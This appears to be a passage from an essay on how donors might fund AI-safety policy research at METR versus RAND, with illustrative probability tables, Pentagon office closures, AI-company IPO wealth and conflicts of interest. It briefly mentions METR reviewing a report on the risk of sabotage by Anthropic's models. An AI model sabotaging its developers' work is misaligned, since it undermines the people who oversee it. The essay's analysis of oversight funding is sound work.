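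The year after METR won its share of the Canary funding, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an appeal for donations that hiring was the main limit on METR's research, and that fundraising limited hiring because AI companies were offering such high pay. One reader praised METR but doubted that it was the best choice for individual effective altruist donors, because it had shown that it could raise money from donors outside the movement, who would probably have spent it less well otherwise. The reader suggested looking at groups that many grantmakers cannot fund because of their tax status.

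That objection could also apply to RAND, which can raise far more money than METR. But a donor who supports RAND's housing research is unlikely to pay for a paper on AGI, so RAND's AI work may still need its own donors. According to RAND's accounts, unspent gifts and pledges for the division that does most of this work rose from $8.6 million to $18.6 million in the year to September 2025, so the need may not be urgent. Some of that money is probably meant for later years, but a new donor should still ask RAND what it could not do without another gift.

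### Two grants of $5 million

Suppose a donor wants officials to hear a warning about misalignment and can give $5 million to either an established center or an independent group. For the grant to make a difference, officials have to pay attention to the work, the warning has to survive drafting and review, and the work has to be something that would not have happened without the grant. The chances given below for each condition are invented for illustration.

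| Assumption | Established center | Independent group |
|---|---|---|
| Officials pay attention | 40% | 15% |
| The warning survives intact | 50% | 90% |
| The work is extra | 50% | 80% |
| All three | 10.0% | 10.8% |

The two grants come out almost equal because the center's better access makes up for its weaker message and the greater likelihood that it would have found the money elsewhere. The calculation multiplies the three chances, so doubling any one of them doubles the result, and the answer depends most on the chance the donor knows least about.

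| Change to the assumptions | Established center | Independent group |
|---|---|---|
| Officials notice the group 5% of the time | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Officials notice the group 30% of the time | 10.0% | 21.6% |
| The center's warning survives 30% of the time | 6.0% | 10.8% |
| The center's warning survives 80% of the time | 16.0% | 10.8% |
| The center's work is extra 20% of the time | 4.0% | 10.8% |
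| The center's work is extra 80% of the time | 16.0% | 10.8% |

With these ranges, the group's chance of being heard matters most. The group is a better choice than the center only if that chance is above about 14 percent, and the chance depends on the audience. A general planning for a war has probably never heard of METR, so even 5 percent may be too high. AI companies know METR well, and five have worked with it on pilot risk assessments. If a company's managers paid attention 40 percent of the time, the group's result would rise to 28.8 percent. Donors should lean toward RAND if they want to reach the Pentagon, and toward METR if they want to change how companies test their models.

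The reader who answered Barnes questioned a different number, the chance that the independent group's work would not have happened without the grant. If other donors would have paid for half of that work, the chance falls from 80 to 50 percent and the group's result falls to 6.8 percent, well below the center's. Berger's claim about Redwood is a reason to raise that chance instead.

The calculation so far treats a distorted message as harmless, but it could do damage if officials who hear mainly about a rival decide to build AI faster. Suppose an intact warning does one unit of good and a distorted one does half a unit of harm. The center's score then falls by half, to 5.0 per 100 grants, while the group's falls only slightly, to 10.2. A donor who thinks distortion does real damage should therefore accept more of it only in return for much better access.

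The comparison also assumes that $5 million buys the same amount of research in both places. Overhead would leave the center less to spend on research, but it can lend a project its lawyers, editors and former officials for a few days each. A small group would have to hire such people.

### When a government patron disappears

A research center's access to officials is less useful if their office closes. On March 13, 2025, defense secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to shut its Office of Net Assessment, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*. The office had existed since 1973 and produced classified studies of threats and opportunities 20 to 30 years away. Few other government offices had a reason to fund studies of AI systems that did not yet exist.

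Hegseth reassigned the office's civilian staff, sent its military personnel back to their services and ended all its contracts, which Breaking Defense expected to affect several Washington think tanks. He also asked for a plan within 30 days to rebuild the office around his own priorities. Five weeks earlier, Senator Charles Grassley had written that the office was wasting money and not doing its job. Two months after the closure, Hegseth cut the testing office that employed many of IDA's analysts.

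In January 2026, Hegseth ordered a 90-day review of the rest of the Pentagon's research system, covering nearly 90 laboratories, FFRDCs and affiliated university centers. DefenseScoop's *Data-backed review exposes urgent friction points threatening U.S. defense research enterprise* reports that the evidence did not support merging or closing them. The reviewers instead recommended changing how the department funds and governs them, and made 14 proposals.

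So a donor need not expect RAND's federal centers to disappear. But the review also found that the main military laboratories had lost about 14 percent of their staff, often in ways their directors had not chosen. An established center can survive even as the people who read its work leave. If turnover like this cut the center's chance of being heard from 40 to 30 percent, its result in the example would fall from 10 to 7.5 percent.

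Closures can also make a gift more useful. A donor who rescues a good project after the government cancels its contract can be fairly sure that the work would not have continued without the gift. The risk is that officials learn to leave such work to donors, and then have less reason to read it.

### Donors who own part of an AI company

Private money may soon be much easier to find. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, or about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027.

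Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that AI companies would create about $370 billion in new charitable assets, assuming that both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, or $37 billion, and put one-thousandth of their giving into AI policy research, the research would receive $37 million a year. That is more than Open Philanthropy's known AI gifts to RAND over two years.

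The money may go elsewhere. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic will keep much of its AI safety research inside the company, and that the one use it has suggested for the fund is helping with AI's effects on jobs. Anthropic has also ruled out lobbying and political giving, but RAND or IAPS could probably still apply for money for ordinary policy studies, which are neither.

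There may also be too few experienced people to spend the money well. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, which introduced a July 2026 debate between Berger and the political theorist Rob Reich, raised the same doubt, as well as the question of what such giving means for democracy. A large influx of money would favor established centers in one respect, because RAND can move experienced analysts onto a new subject faster than METR can recruit them.

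A donor with Anthropic shares has a conflict of interest, because many of the reports they might fund would recommend rules for Anthropic or its competitors, and those rules could change the value of the shares. Even if the donor is sincere, officials would have reason to wonder why a group the donor funded had been stricter with one company than with another.

METR has already tightened its policy on gifts from employees of AI companies. At the time of Barnes's appeal, it would consider such gifts if the donors were not senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses any gift made by these employees or at their direction. This protects its reviews, such as one of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models, but METR is also turning away money from some of the people most likely to care about its work.

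It is less clear what should happen when an Anthropic employee gives to a shared fund whose staff then choose METR. Coefficient Giving increasingly works this way. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that in 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than herself and Dustin Moskovitz. That was up to a fifth of the total, which Berger (2026) put at more than $1 billion in *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Berger denies that Coefficient Giving is "the Anthropic Foundation". A shared fund keeps the donor out of the decision, but its staff still know which donors they hope will give again.

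*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) argues that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations. Suppose a group gets 80 percent of its budget from people who hold AI shares, and their giving falls in proportion to the share price. If a serious accident halved the price, the group would lose 40 percent of its budget just when governments most needed its advice. If these donors supplied only 30 percent of the budget, it would lose 15 percent. Donors could prevent much of this loss by selling their shares early and paying several years of a grant at once.

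RAND faces an extra risk because the Pentagon has quarreled with Anthropic and attacked effective altruism. RAND could expect to lose more money than it gained from a $10 million gift from an Anthropic founder if the gift raised the chance of losing the $452.5 million Pentagon order of July 2026 by more than about 2.2 percentage points. An independent group with no Pentagon contracts could take the same gift without that risk.

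### Joint projects and loans of staff

A donor can fund both kinds of organization. RAND and METR already share a grant for Canary, and RAND's own tests of AI systems are mainly about misuse, according to METR, so the two overlap little. Their proposal to the Audacious Project aims to make it possible by 2027 to test any new AI system rigorously for safety before its release. The money came from a group of mainstream philanthropists, so it probably displaced little of what AI safety donors would have given anyway.

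In the earlier example, a joint project might have a 35 percent chance of being heard, a 75 percent chance of keeping its message and a 65 percent chance of adding something that would not have happened otherwise. The chance of all three is 17.1 percent, which is higher than for either grant alone. But a partnership could also combine the partners' weaknesses. If officials noticed the project only 15 percent of the time, and RAND's reviewers softened the message as often as before, the combined chance would be 4.9 percent. A donor can reduce that risk by insisting that each partner be free to publish its own findings, including where it disagrees with the other.

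Lending staff through secondments is cheaper. Independent groups already supply people to government less formally. In 2025, alumni of GovAI programs moved on to the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute, and GovAI planned to expand its presence in Washington. Berger told Smith that government AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff. A donor could pay for a METR researcher to spend a year at RAND, learning how defense officials make decisions and checking that warnings about misalignment stay in final drafts. A RAND analyst could spend a year at METR and return better able to judge companies' claims about their models.

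The visitor would have a job to return to if a government office closed or a sponsor lost interest, which would make it easier to object when colleagues watered down a conclusion. The visitor would also bring the home organization's views and its donors' interests, and RAND would need to disclose both in anything the visitor helped write.
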